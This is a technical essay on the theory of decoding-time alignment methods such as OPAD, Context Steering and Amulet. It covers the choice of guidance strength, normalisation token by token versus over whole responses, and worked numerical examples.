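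That evidence could come from a modest set of answers that people wrote or approved. A program would run the model over each answer with and without the principle and record each token's log ratio. At each position it would also compute KL(π_c ‖ π_0), the expected log ratio of a token sampled from the prompted model. If the answers' average log ratio is higher than the average KL, a little guidance raises the likelihood of those answers. The drawback is that a method whose main attraction is needing no data would now need some, although far less than training does.

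### How strong the guidance should be

Brekelmans and colleagues also note that log Z(γ) is strictly convex, so its slope always increases. The divergence from the target therefore falls to a single minimum and then rises. This minimum is where the guided distribution and the target have the same mean log ratio, which happens at β ≈ 1.16 in the poet example.

| Strength | Mean log ratio of the output | KL from target, KL(T ‖ p) | KL from unprompted, KL(p ‖ π_0) |
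|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.11 |
| β = 2 | 0.230 | 0.017 | 0.26 |
| β = 1.16 | 0.315 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 0.346 | 0.004 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.523 | 0.131 | 0.90 |

The target's own mean log ratio is 0.315. Guidance at β = 2 falls short of it, β = 1 slightly overshoots, and β = 0.5 overshoots so far that the result is worse than plain prompting. In this example any β above about 0.56 beats prompting, so β doesn't need to be chosen precisely. The range of β that beats prompting shrinks as the prompted model gets better at following the principle, and disappears when the model follows it perfectly.

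The last column rises throughout because its slope is γ times the variance of the log ratio under the guided distribution, which is positive whenever the principle has any effect. The surrogate that Proposition 1 proposes to maximise therefore does not show when to stop. Between β = 1 and β = 0.5, it nearly doubles while the fit becomes more than thirty times worse. For the same reason, a large shift away from the unprompted model is weak evidence of good alignment, though Zhu and colleagues present OPAD's larger shift, compared with RLHF, as a strength. Their trial of β = 0.5, which did worse than plain prompting, looks like an overshoot.

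A model can also overdo a principle without any guidance. If the target were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prompted model would already use "Ah" too often, and the best γ would be about 0.54, roughly halfway between the unprompted and prompted predictions. OPAD cannot reach that point, because every positive β gives a γ above 1. If people would accept only "Ah", however, the target would have the highest possible mean log ratio, and more guidance would always be better. Most principles about tone or length presumably fall between these two cases, since people who want a poetic answer don't all want the same first word.

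The two predictions determine the path and the mean log ratio at every point on it, but not the best β, because the target's mean log ratio depends on what people want. Two groups could use the same model and the same principle, "be concise", and need different values of β because one group likes a sentence of explanation and the other doesn't.

### A later version of the argument

MATO, Luo and colleagues' method for balancing several principles, relies on a revised form of Zhu and colleagues' argument. The method first merges the predictions made under the different principles into one distribution, π′, and then pushes the output away from the unprompted distribution while keeping it near π′. Their appendix explains why the result should approach the ideal policy.

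Their account improves on the original in several ways. They include the penalty for leaving π′ in the argument and state that the method is not meant to produce arbitrary divergence. They also require the support of the target T to lie within that of π′. Proposition 1 omits this condition, without which KL(T ‖ π′) would be infinite. Finally, they claim only that the conditions "approximately hold", and they call the result an interpretation rather than a proof.

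Luo and colleagues assume that the unprompted model fits the target relatively poorly and that π′ fits it better. This still leaves the central gap, because the exact condition requires π′ to fit better by more than KL(π′ ‖ π_0), and they do not derive such an inequality.

In the egg example, suppose the prompted distribution π′ is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence from the target is 0.27 for the unprompted distribution and only 0.05 for π′, so the assumptions hold comfortably. But π′ already gives "Seven" a higher probability than the target does, and guidance at β = 1 raises the divergence to 0.57, about twice what it is without any principle.

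Performance dropped significantly when Luo and colleagues removed the objective's reward for moving away from the unprompted model, and it also fell when they removed the penalty for leaving π′. The best setting gave the penalty twice the weight of the reward. Solving their simplified objective with those weights gives OPAD's formula at β = 1, with π′ in place of π_c, although MATO itself takes only a limited number of steps towards that solution. Pushing away from the unprompted model seems to have helped in their tests, which used other language models as judges. This suggests that their prompted models often fell short of the principles, an assumption the theory needs but cannot justify on its own.

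### Very small probabilities

Proposition 1 requires the unprompted distribution to have the broader support, because KL(π_c ‖ π_0) could otherwise be infinite. For the same reason, Dekoninck and colleagues assume that no token has zero probability in any of the distributions they combine. Softmax guarantees this, but it also gives the prompted and unprompted distributions identical support. The filtering that Zhu and colleagues describe in their proof must therefore come from differences between positive probabilities, not from a difference in support.

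As with the stray fragment in the previous section, a tiny denominator can make strong guidance favour a very improbable token. To see what this does to the fit, add a fourth word, "Behold", to the poet example, with a probability of 0.001 under the principle and 0.00001 without it. At γ = 3, which is β = 0.5, its weight before normalisation is

0.001³ / 0.00001² = 10.

The other three words have a combined weight of 1.96, so "Behold" gets 84 per cent of the guided distribution. If the target assigns it a probability of 0.001, as the prompted model does, the divergence from the target rises from 0.13 to about 1.9. Yet "Behold" adds less than 0.005 to KL(π_c ‖ π_0), so monitoring that divergence would reveal almost nothing of the problem.

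The outcome also depends heavily on the exact value of a tiny unprompted probability, which training does little to make accurate. If the unprompted probability of "Behold" were 0.00005 instead of 0.00001, still negligible for ordinary sampling, its share would drop from 84 to 17 per cent. Zhu and colleagues list a related limitation, that a reward based on KL divergence may miss nuances of alignment when the prompted and unprompted predictions overlap very little. Extreme ratios occur when this overlap is low.

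A simple remedy is the plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding, which keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. In OPAD, it would be natural to apply the cut-off to the prompted probabilities. In the poet example, the top token has a probability of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.05. The cut-off keeps "It", which has a probability of 0.1, and removes "Behold", which is below the threshold.

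The threshold scales with the top token's probability, so the cut-off is strictest where the model is most certain. Li and colleagues illustrate this with "unicorn", which their models split into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio is almost zero and, without the cut-off, bad continuations score higher. The cut-off leaves only "orn", because every other token has a probability below a tenth of 0.99. OPAD is less prone to favouring bad continuations, but it can still do so. At γ = 3, a stray token with the probabilities of "Behold" would have a weight of 10, against about 1 for "orn", and the model would misspell "unicorn".

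However, the cut-off can also remove tokens that the principle favours. Suppose the prompted model still gives "The" 0.90 and has raised "Ah" from 0.004 to only 0.08. The principle has made "Ah" twenty times as likely, and guidance at β = 1 would choose it. But the threshold is 0.09, so the cut-off removes "Ah" however strong the guidance is. Guidance is supposed to help in cases like this, where the model follows the principle only weakly. Li and colleagues found a threshold of one tenth robust across several kinds of text, but they were comparing a large and a small model, and a lower value may suit a comparison of prompts.

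The cut-off also fits the theory poorly. Once it gives a token zero probability, KL(T ‖ p) is infinite if the target ever uses that token. By this measure, a harmless loss of one opening in a thousand is worse than any amount of overshoot. This is a good reason not to treat KL divergence from the target as a complete measure of quality, even when the target is known.

### Minimising the same divergence

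Much of the work on controlling language models tries to keep the divergence from the original model small. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, observe that models optimised only for a reward often lose coherence and fluency, which researchers commonly blame on straying too far from the original. Their method lets a developer specify averages for the output, for example that every text should be about sports and half should mention a female character. Among all distributions with those averages, it selects the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, to preserve the original's good qualities, and then trains a model to approximate it. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) still takes this approach, maximising a reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference model.

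OPAD's objective is compatible with that of Khalifa and colleagues, although OPAD appears to maximise what they minimise. Khalifa and colleagues show that the solution to their problem multiplies the original probabilities by an exponential of the constrained features. If π_0 is the original model and the log ratio r(y) is the only feature, the solution is π_0(y) · exp(γ · r(y)) / Z(γ), which is the guided distribution. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the same result from the theory of hypothesis testing. For each guided distribution, therefore, no other distribution with the same mean log ratio is closer to the unprompted model.

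Guidance at β = 1, for instance, gives a mean log ratio of 0.346 and a divergence from π_0 of 0.46. A distribution that opened with "Ah" and "It" half the time each would have almost the same mean log ratio, but a divergence of 1.26. Taken literally, the surrogate in Proposition 1 would score this distribution higher than the guided one, but OPAD's actual objective scores the guided one higher.

Khalifa and colleagues use an identity, named after Pythagoras because of its resemblance to the theorem about right-angled triangles, that separates the useful part of a divergence from the rest. For any distribution *q*, if *p* is the guided distribution with the same mean log ratio, then

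KL(q ‖ π_0) = KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π_0).

For the mixture of "Ah" and "It", the divergence of 1.26 from the unprompted model is the sum of two parts. The first, 0.46, is the least divergence that can achieve the mixture's mean log ratio, and the other 0.80 does not increase adherence to the principle. A large divergence from the unprompted model can therefore reflect strong adherence to the principle, damage unrelated to it, or both.

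Applying the identity to the target also shows how much guidance can achieve. The target's divergence from π_0 is 0.405, and the best guided distribution accounts for 0.403 of that. The remaining error of 0.002 arises because the target leaves "It" at 0.10, whereas the best guided distribution lowers it to about 0.083. Changing the strength β cannot remove this error, since β only moves the output along one path. The error is tiny here because the example is tidy, but if the model misunderstood what people mean by a poetic answer, the path would run in the wrong direction and the error could be most of the total.

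In practice, the two approaches differ in how users set the stopping point. In Khalifa and colleagues' example, the developer asks for 50 per cent of texts to mention a female character, and anyone can check the result by counting. Few people could say what mean log ratio a poetic answer should have, so a user of OPAD must choose β by reading the output or testing it against examples.

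## Theory: choosing token by token versus choosing whole responses

People judge whole responses, and OPAD's objective is also defined over whole responses. Zhu and colleagues write KL(π_c ‖ π_0) as the expected sum of the log ratios of all tokens in a response from the prompted model. The program, however, chooses one token at a time and applies the formula for the guided distribution separately at each position. Choosing the best distribution for each next token does not produce the best distribution over responses.

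### Two ways to normalise

For a whole response *y*, the solution to the objective is

P_whole(y) = π_c(y)^γ · π_0(y)^(1−γ) / Z.

Here π_c(y) and π_0(y) are the probabilities of the complete response y, and Z is the sum of the numerator over every response the model could write, so Z is the same for all responses.

Token-by-token guidance instead normalises at every position. Multiplying the guided probabilities of all *n* tokens gives

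P_token(y) = π_c(y)^γ · π_0(y)^(1−γ) / ( Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n ),

where Z_t is the sum over the vocabulary at position *t*. The numerator is the same as before. But Z_t depends on the text before position *t*, so the rule divides different responses by different numbers.

Sanchez and colleagues do not address this difference. They connect the whole-response formula to the token version with a chain of "proportional to" signs, which would be correct only if the product of the normalisers were the same for every response. *Cola2* (2026), which applies guidance to a diffusion-based language model, acknowledges that reweighting each token's probabilities does not guarantee the matching formula for the complete text.

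When γ is above 1, Z_t equals 1 if the principle leaves the prediction at position *t* unchanged, and is larger than 1 otherwise. Compared with token-by-token guidance, the whole-response formula therefore favours responses that reach positions where the principle changes the prediction a lot.

### A two-token example

Suppose the model answers the question about the moon in two words. The first word is "It" or "Our", each with probability 0.5, whether or not the prompt tells the model to be a poet. After "It", the principle doesn't change the probabilities for the second word. After "Our", the second word is "silver" or "natural" (as in "natural satellite"), and the principle raises the probability of "silver" from 0.1 to 0.5.

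At γ = 2, token-by-token guidance leaves the opening at 50–50, because both log ratios there are zero. After "Our", the weights are 0.5²/0.1 = 2.5 for "silver" and 0.5²/0.9 = 0.28 for "natural". Dividing by their sum, 2.78, gives "silver" a probability of 0.9.

The whole-response formula does not divide by 2.78 at that point, so the responses beginning with "Our" keep a combined weight of 0.5 × 2.78 = 1.39, against 0.5 for those beginning with "It". A response sampled from this formula therefore begins with "Our" about 74% of the time.

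| Response | Unprompted | Prompted | Token by token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It … | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.265 |
| Our silver | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.662 |
| Our natural | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.074 |

The token rule does not account for the fact that "Our" leads to text the principle favours, but it still achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement over plain prompting. At β = 1, OPAD's objective for whole responses is 0.255 for plain prompting, 0.511 for the token rule and 0.636 for the whole-response formula.

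The example is also deliberately extreme. A model told to be a poet would probably give "Our" a higher probability from the start, because its prediction for the first word reflects what tends to follow. The token rule would then amplify that early shift.

### Residual energy-based models

Zhu and colleagues discuss normalisation in an appendix comparing OPAD with residual energy-based models. Such a model multiplies a language model's probability for a text by exp(−E), where the energy E, a trained score for the entire text, is lower for better texts. OPAD's formula has the same form, with the reward in place of −E. The energy-based model has to normalise over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so the usual approach is to sample texts from the language model and reweight them. OPAD only has to sum over the vocabulary at each step.

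Zhu and colleagues present this as a convenience with no real drawback, but in the moon example the two normalisations give different results even without training. They credit global normalisation with reducing exposure bias, a mismatch that arises because a model learns from existing text but later has to continue its own. Because OPAD involves no training, they conclude that it doesn't need global normalisation for this purpose.

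Including the previous token's log ratio in OPAD's reward doesn't make choosing token by token equivalent to choosing whole responses, because the missing information concerns tokens the model has not written yet.

### Which distribution fits the target better

A higher value of the objective is useful only if it brings the output closer to what people want. In the moon example, the whole-response formula fits the target better than the token rule if people would open with "Our" more than about 62% of the time. Below that, the token rule fits better. (The threshold is log 1.89 / log 2.78, where 1.89 is the whole-response normaliser Z.)

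The whole-response formula can even apply a principle less strongly than the token rule does. Suppose "be concise" affects only whether the model stops at the end of each sentence, and raises the probability of stopping from 0.05 to 0.30. The average answer then falls from 20 sentences to 3.3. At γ = 2, the token rule stops with probability 0.78 and writes 1.3 sentences on average, while the whole-response formula stops with probability 0.48 and writes 2.1. The token rule is therefore better for someone who wants one-sentence answers. The whole-response formula stops less often because continuing leads to another sentence ending where the principle again makes stopping six times as likely, and the formula counts that future log ratio in favour of continuing.

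The one-token condition from the previous section extends to whole responses under the token rule. The divergence from the target to the rule's output is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over texts drawn from the target, so a small increase in γ above 1 helps if the condition holds on average across the positions in those texts. The test proposed in the previous section, which compares the average log ratio of approved answers with the average KL(π_c ‖ π_0), needs no correction for normalisation.

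### What a correction needs

A program can sample from the whole-response distribution one token at a time if it multiplies each candidate's weight under the token rule by a look-ahead factor:

V(y) = average of exp( sum of future log ratios / β ),

where the average is over continuations that the prompted model would write after *y*. In the moon example, V is 1 for "It" and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 2.78 for "Our", which gives the 74% again. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove an equivalent result for a simpler distribution based on a single prediction. On the last token there is nothing left to look ahead to, so the two methods agree.

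Computing the exact factor requires a sum over all possible continuations, so a program has to estimate it. One way is to train a value function, a network that predicts future reward from an unfinished text, as Controlled Decoding does for ordinary rewards. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains similar networks, called twist functions, to estimate the expected future value of a score known only for the finished text. For OPAD, the log ratios could supply the training signal without human labels, but training a network for each new principle would remove much of the appeal of a tuning-free method.

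Another approach is to sample some continuations and average the results. Ji and colleagues take the eight most probable candidates and sample eight continuations of each, working in blocks of tokens to limit computation. Even so, one setting took an average of about 13 seconds per mathematics problem with a 7-billion-parameter model. A version for OPAD would also need to compute the unprompted probabilities of every continuation, although scoring existing text is faster than generating it.

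Sequential Monte Carlo extends several unfinished responses, called particles, in parallel. The program adds one token to each particle, updates its weight, and occasionally resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. If the token rule chooses the tokens, each particle's weight is multiplied by the normaliser Z_t at each position. With ten particles in the moon example, about five would begin with "It" and five with "Our". At the second position their weights would be 1 and 2.78, so on average about 74% of the particles would begin with "Our" after resampling.

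*Power-SMC* (2026) proves a related result for sharpening a single prediction. Among methods that use only the text so far, low-temperature sampling is the only one whose weight update doesn't depend on which token it draws. OPAD's rule has the same property for guidance, so it is a good starting point for this correction.

The weights change only once a response reaches the point where the principle matters, so if the benefit of an opening appears 200 tokens later, the program may already have dropped every particle with that opening. Zhao and colleagues' twist functions address this problem by estimating the benefit in advance.

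More particles give a better approximation but take more time. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the time per answer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing structured data. Ordinary generation took 0.33 seconds, and combining two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75.

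### How much the difference matters in practice

Chan and colleagues multiply predictions from different prompts rather than dividing one by another, but their method has the same normalisation problem. In a small demonstration, they combined GPT-2's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. The token-level product gave too much weight to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. The whole-response product gave more weight to "Carl Sagan". Its probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with those from a prompt asking for a "physicist and author", compared with only 0.090 for the token-level product.

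The gain was smaller on a practical task. When Phi-4 sorted words alphabetically, accuracy rose from 26.2% with the token-level product to 28.5% with ten particles, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly.

Power sampling provides more evidence that choosing token by token differs from choosing whole responses. It raises the probability of a whole text to a power α, whereas low-temperature sampling does this separately for each token. For texts of equal length, power sampling is equivalent to the guidance formula with an unprompted model that gives every token equal probability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the equivalence of power sampling and low-temperature sampling a common misconception. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that guesses an answer 60% of the time and plans first 40% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer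 95% of the time, and guessing does so 55% of the time. At α = 4, the model plans only 16.5% of the time under low-temperature sampling, but about 55% of the time under power sampling.

Karan and Du approximated power sampling by repeatedly rewriting the end of a response and accepting or rejecting each revision according to its probability. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 69.0% with low-temperature sampling to 74.8%, but required generating almost nine times as many tokens as usual. On their test of general helpfulness, which is closer to OPAD's use, the score rose from 5.3 to 8.6 for the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B but fell slightly, from 18.2 to 17.7, for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Phi was the only instruction-tuned model of the three they tested, and OPAD's developers mostly use instruction-tuned models. This small drop on one model is weak evidence,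 but it gives no reason to expect a large gain for OPAD.

Other results are less favourable to whole-response sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, against 13.33% for greedy decoding and 9.58% for standard sampling. On 90 earlier problems, it only matched standard sampling, at 10%, and greedy decoding did slightly better. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that power sampling favours tokens after which the rest of the text is more predictable, which may explain the increase, since repetition is very predictable. OPAD's formula would have this problem only where the principle itself made repetition more likely, because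 dividing by π_0 removes whatever the two predictions share.

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) directly tests a token-level shortcut. The method multiplies a model's predictions after several separate attempts at reasoning and normalises the product at each token. A correction with eight particles resampled 2.74 times per programming problem on average, so the particles' weights often differed considerably. But the correction mostly changed the surface form of the answers rather than task performance, and the paper kept the token-level rule, which needs less compute.

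The token rule is probably good enough for short answers, and for principles about tone or persona that a model can express almost anywhere in a response, because different openings then leave similar opportunities to follow the principle and the normalisers should largely balance out. The rule is riskier when an early choice determines whether the model can follow the principle much later, as when a user asks for an argument that ends by overturning its own premise. For such cases, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) suggests a compromise from power sampling, which is to use the extra computation only at the few positions where possible continuations diverge.

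A developer can check for the problem with little extra computation, because OPAD already computes every normaliser Z_t. The developer can sample several responses to the same question and multiply the normalisers along each one to get the relative weights that sequential Monte Carlo would use. If the weights are similar, the correction would change little among those responses. If they differ widely, the correction might matter, though the programming experiment shows that it doesn't always.

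Zhu and colleagues' main results can't settle which distribution is better for written principles. They used greedy decoding, which samples from neither distribution.

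## Theory: other derivations from the same pair of predictions

OPAD, Linear Alignment, Context Steering and Amulet all amplify the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, but each has its own justification. Context Steering is OPAD's rule with a wider range of settings. Amulet is OPAD's rule at a strength that depends on how long an optimisation runs. Linear Alignment differs more, because it fixes the size of the adjustment at each token instead of multiplying the principle's effect by a constant.

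In the poet example, the principle changes the probabilities of "The", "Ah" and "It" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the log ratios are −0.34, +0.69 and 0. OPAD at β = 1, which is equivalent to a guidance strength of γ = 2, raises the probability of "Ah" further, to 0.64.

### Linear Alignment

Linear Alignment, published in 2024, tries to estimate where RLHF would move the next-token prediction and to go there in one step. Its objective is to

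maximise E_p[Q(y)] subject to D(p, π) ≤ δ.

Here Q(y) is the value of token *y*, the expected reward after choosing it and continuing the answer. π is the starting prediction, D measures how far *p* has moved from it, and δ is the limit on that movement.

Nobody knows Q, so the derivation replaces it with a straight-line approximation, a first-order Taylor expansion. If μ is the list of the model's outputs for all tokens, then near the starting point

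Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ_start) + g · (μ − μ_start),

where the gradient *g* is the direction in which the value rises fastest. The next step is to maximise this approximation within the limit. If D depends only on the ordinary Euclidean length of μ − μ_start, the permitted outputs form a ball around the starting point. A linear function is largest where the direction *g* meets the surface of the ball, so

μ* = μ_start + s · g / ‖g‖,

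where *s* is the radius and ‖g‖ is the length of *g*. The published formula, which Zhu and colleagues reproduce when they describe their baselines, has the fraction that determines *s* upside down, so a looser limit would give a shorter step. This has no practical effect, because the developers set the step size by hand.

To derive the gradient, the developers score an output by how much more the model favours it under the desired principle than under the average of all the principles it might have received. They equate that average with the unprompted prediction, an assumption that the Bayesian interpretation of guidance also needs. The gradient is then the prompted prediction minus the unprompted one. This is a definition, and the derivation gives no independent reason to think the difference points towards what people want.

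The derivation treats μ sometimes as probabilities and sometimes as logits, but the algorithm updates logits. In the poet example, if we take log-probabilities as the logits, *g* is the list of log ratios and its length is 0.77. A step of length 1 from the prompted prediction adds 1/0.77 = 1.30 times the log ratios. This is the same as guidance with γ = 2.30 and gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.70 and 0.07. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the starting point includes the principle. If the step starts from the unprompted prediction instead, γ is 1.30 and the probability of "Ah" rises only to 0.47.

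### Why Linear Alignment needs a small change

Zhu and colleagues object that Linear Alignment works only if the principle is "subtle", since a principle that changes the predictions a lot gives a poor estimate of the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, so the difference between two predictions can approximate it only when they are close together. If the principle makes the model write poetry instead of plain explanations, the difference gives only the average direction between two distant points, which may not be the best direction from the starting point.

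The straight-line approximation also gets worse as the step gets longer. Suppose people are happiest when the model opens with "Ah" with probability 0.6, and the value falls with the square of the distance from 0.6. Starting from the prompted probability of 0.4, the approximation predicts a gain of 0.04 for a move to 0.5, and the true gain is 0.03. For a move to 0.8, it predicts a gain of 0.16, but the true gain is zero because 0.8 is as far from 0.6 as 0.4 is.

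Updating probabilities instead of logits can produce an invalid probability when the change is large. If the principle raised the probability of "Ah" from 0.05 to 0.60, another step of the same size would raise it to 1.15. Updating the logits avoids this problem but does not remove the approximation errors.

OPAD's expected reward is exactly linear in the probabilities, so its derivation needs no Taylor expansion. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that large changes are a problem for Linear Alignment's argument in particular. That doesn't mean OPAD handles large changes well, because it can overshoot too.

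In the developers' own tests on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, Linear Alignment beat Vicuna-7B's ordinary answers on 41% of questions and lost on 19%. Principle prompting won on 31% and lost on 16%, so the prompt accounted for much of the gain. The gap between the two methods was wider on the much larger Qwen-72B-Chat, where Linear Alignment won on 32% and lost on 14%, while prompting won on 16% and lost on 15%.

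### Context Steering

He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, set out to control how far an answer reflects a piece of information about the user, such as "I am a toddler". They define the context's influence on a token as the difference between its logits with and without the context, and add a multiple of that influence to the prompted logits:

steered logit = logit_c + λ · (logit_c − logit_0).

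This is the guidance formula with γ = 1 + λ, so a positive λ is the same as 1/β in OPAD. In the poet example, λ = 1 raises "Ah" to 0.64, as β = 1 does. He and colleagues also print a version for the probability of a whole text, but its exponent is λ instead of the 1 + λ that the token formula implies. They must have intended the token formula, because they describe λ = 0 as ordinary prompting, and the whole-text version would ignore the context at λ = 0.

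Context Steering assumes only that the difference in logits measures the context's influence, and it leaves the choice of λ to the user. It has no objective to maximise and makes no claim about a target distribution, so its justification is weaker than OPAD's, but it also relies on fewer assumptions that could be wrong.

It also allows negative values of λ, which give strengths OPAD cannot reach. Values between −1 and 0 suit a model that overdoes a principle, as in the earlier case where the best γ was about 0.54, or λ ≈ −0.46.

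Below −1, the formula pushes the answer away from the context. He and colleagues found that negative values had a less noticeable effect than positive ones, and suggested that the reverse of a context has no clear meaning. For example, a person who isn't a toddler could be a teenager or a physics professor. When they told Llama-2-7B-Chat that the user had got a D− in elementary school science and set λ = −3, it wrongly described Newton's second law as the law of torque. When the context said the user was a toddler and λ was 3, the answer included "WOWZA!", giggles and an offer to bounce the user on a knee.

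### Inferring the strength from a text

He and colleagues also run the formula in reverse. Given a finished text, they ask which value of λ would have made it most likely. If every candidate value is equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(λ | text) = P_λ(text) / Σ P_λ′(text),

where P_λ(text) is the probability of the text at strength λ and the sum runs over the candidates. They write the sum as an integral and use a set of candidates in practice.

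Suppose the candidate values of λ are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a poem opens with "Ah". The four values give that word probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.64 and 0.82. Dividing each by their total gives posterior probabilities of 0.10, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.40. If the poem opened with "The" instead, the posterior would favour the lower values, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.08. One word is weak evidence, but the program multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a text, so a long text can identify λ quite precisely.

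OPAD's theory gives no way to choose β, but this calculation could provide one: choose the strength that makes a set of approved answers most likely. If ten such answers opened with "Ah" six times, "The" three times and "It" once, the likelihood would peak at λ ≈ 0.86, or β ≈ 1.16, the optimum found earlier for a target with those proportions. He and colleagues don't use their inference this way. They say the choice of λ depends on the task, and warn that values of 4 or more usually cause numerical problems.

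They themselves use it to interpret text. For instance, a statement that strongly supports tax cuts should imply a high λ for a context describing a conservative speaker. A single context can mislead. The context "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes all talk of science and engineering more likely, whatever the speaker's ability, so He and colleagues recommend contrasting it with a context describing high proficiency.

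They also hold λ fixed and compare contexts to work out what a hateful tweet implies. For tweets about Black people, with two possible implied statements, the method chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a language model asked to classify the tweets and 88% for human labellers. For tweets about immigrants, with three possible statements, the method scored 47%, the language model 37% and human labellers 64%. The method did not beat the language model in every case. For tweets about Muslims, also with two possible statements, it scored 60.5% and the language model 62%.

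For their main result on generation, He and colleagues had 15 people rate how well 70 film descriptions reflected a stated taste. Ratings rose with λ, with a rank correlation of 0.67. However, the participants rated personalisation, and a more personalised answer can be worse. For a user who likes comedies, the model with ordinary prompting warned that *Blade Runner 2049* might not suit them. At λ = 3, it emphasised humorous exchanges between replicants and called one actor's delivery campy. Accuracy on a separate test of science questions fell by no more than 4.6% at that setting.

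### Amulet

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as a separate online-learning problem, in which an algorithm makes a series of choices and gets new information after each one. A standard strategy, "follow the regularised leader", picks the option with the highest total score over all rounds so far, after subtracting a penalty that keeps its choices stable. In *Amulet*, the options are next-token distributions, and all the rounds take place before the program picks the token.

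The first distribution, p_1, is the prompted prediction π_c. In round *t*, Amulet gives each token the utility

u_t(y) = α · ( log p_t(y) − log π_0(y) ),

where α is a positive constant. In round 1 this is α times OPAD's reward. In later rounds p_t has already moved away from π_0, so the utilities grow. Amulet then chooses the distribution *p* that maximises

Σ [ E_p[u_i] − κ · KL(p ‖ π_c) ] − (1/η) · KL(p ‖ p_t),

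with the sum running over rounds 1 to *t*. The penalty weighted by κ (λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) keeps the result near the prompted prediction. The final term is the regulariser. It limits the change from one round to the next, and a higher learning rate η weakens it.

Setting the derivative to zero, as in OPAD's derivation, gives the closed form

log p_{t+1} = [ η · Σ u_i + κηt · log π_c + log p_t ] / (κηt + 1) + constant,

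where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Each round therefore needs only a little arithmetic on predictions the program already has. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 60 iterations took 113 milliseconds per token, against 102 for one.

### What the iterations do to the strength

Amulet's closed form looks more elaborate than OPAD's, but every distribution it produces is an ordinary guided distribution. Suppose the distributions up to round *t* all have the form log p_i = log π_0 + γ_i · r + constant, where *r* is the original log ratio. Each utility is then αγ_i · r plus a constant. Substituting these into the closed form gives another distribution of the same form, with strength

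γ_{t+1} = [ αη · (γ_1 + … + γ_t) + κηt + γ_t ] / (κηt + 1).

The first distribution is the prompted one, so γ_1 = 1, and the later values of γ follow from it. Zhang and colleagues set α = κ = 2 and η = 10, and scores were highest between 40 and 80 iterations in most of their tests. With those settings, the poet example develops as follows.

| Iterations | Strength γ | Equivalent β | The | Ah | It |
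|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none (plain prompting) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 4.52 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 5.63 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 6.15 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The strength depends only on the settings and the number of iterations, so it is the same for every token of every answer. A program could compute the strength, 5.63, once and apply the guidance formula directly, with the same result as running 60 iterations.

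The online-learning framework adds so little because no new information arrives between rounds. The two predictions stay fixed, and each new utility comes from the algorithm's own previous output. Zhang and colleagues note that the framework also allows other utilities, such as feedback from people or an environment. These could add new information in later rounds.

If α equals κ, the strength grows without bound. Each new value is roughly one more than the average of the earlier values, so doubling the number of iterations adds about 0.7, and in the limit all the probability goes to the token with the highest log ratio. If α is smaller than κ, the strength approaches κ/(κ − α). For example, α = 1 and κ = 2 give γ = 2, which is OPAD at β = 1.

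Zhang and colleagues prove that the iterations converge quickly to an optimal distribution, but their proof doesn't cover the version they tested. It requires η · (κ + 1) to be less than 1 and α to be 1, whereas in their experiments these are 30 and 2. They found that too many iterations reduced performance, and suggest that the method was overfitting a utility that only approximates people's preferences. Growing strength is a more specific explanation, since more iterations push the output past the target.

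Zhang and colleagues' tests of α and κ fit this account. They varied each from 1 to 10 on one model, with "creative" as the preference. In both cases the score rose until the parameter reached 2, fell between 2 and 4, and then levelled off. With 60 iterations, raising α from 2 to 4 increases the strength from 5.6 to more than 100, and raising κ from 2 to 4 lowers it to just under 2, so both changes move the strength away from a good value. The results for η fit less well. They report that the score rose sharply as η increased from its lowest values, but the formula gives a strength of about 5.5 at η = 2 and 5.6 at η = 10. Random variation in the sampled answers might explain that rise.

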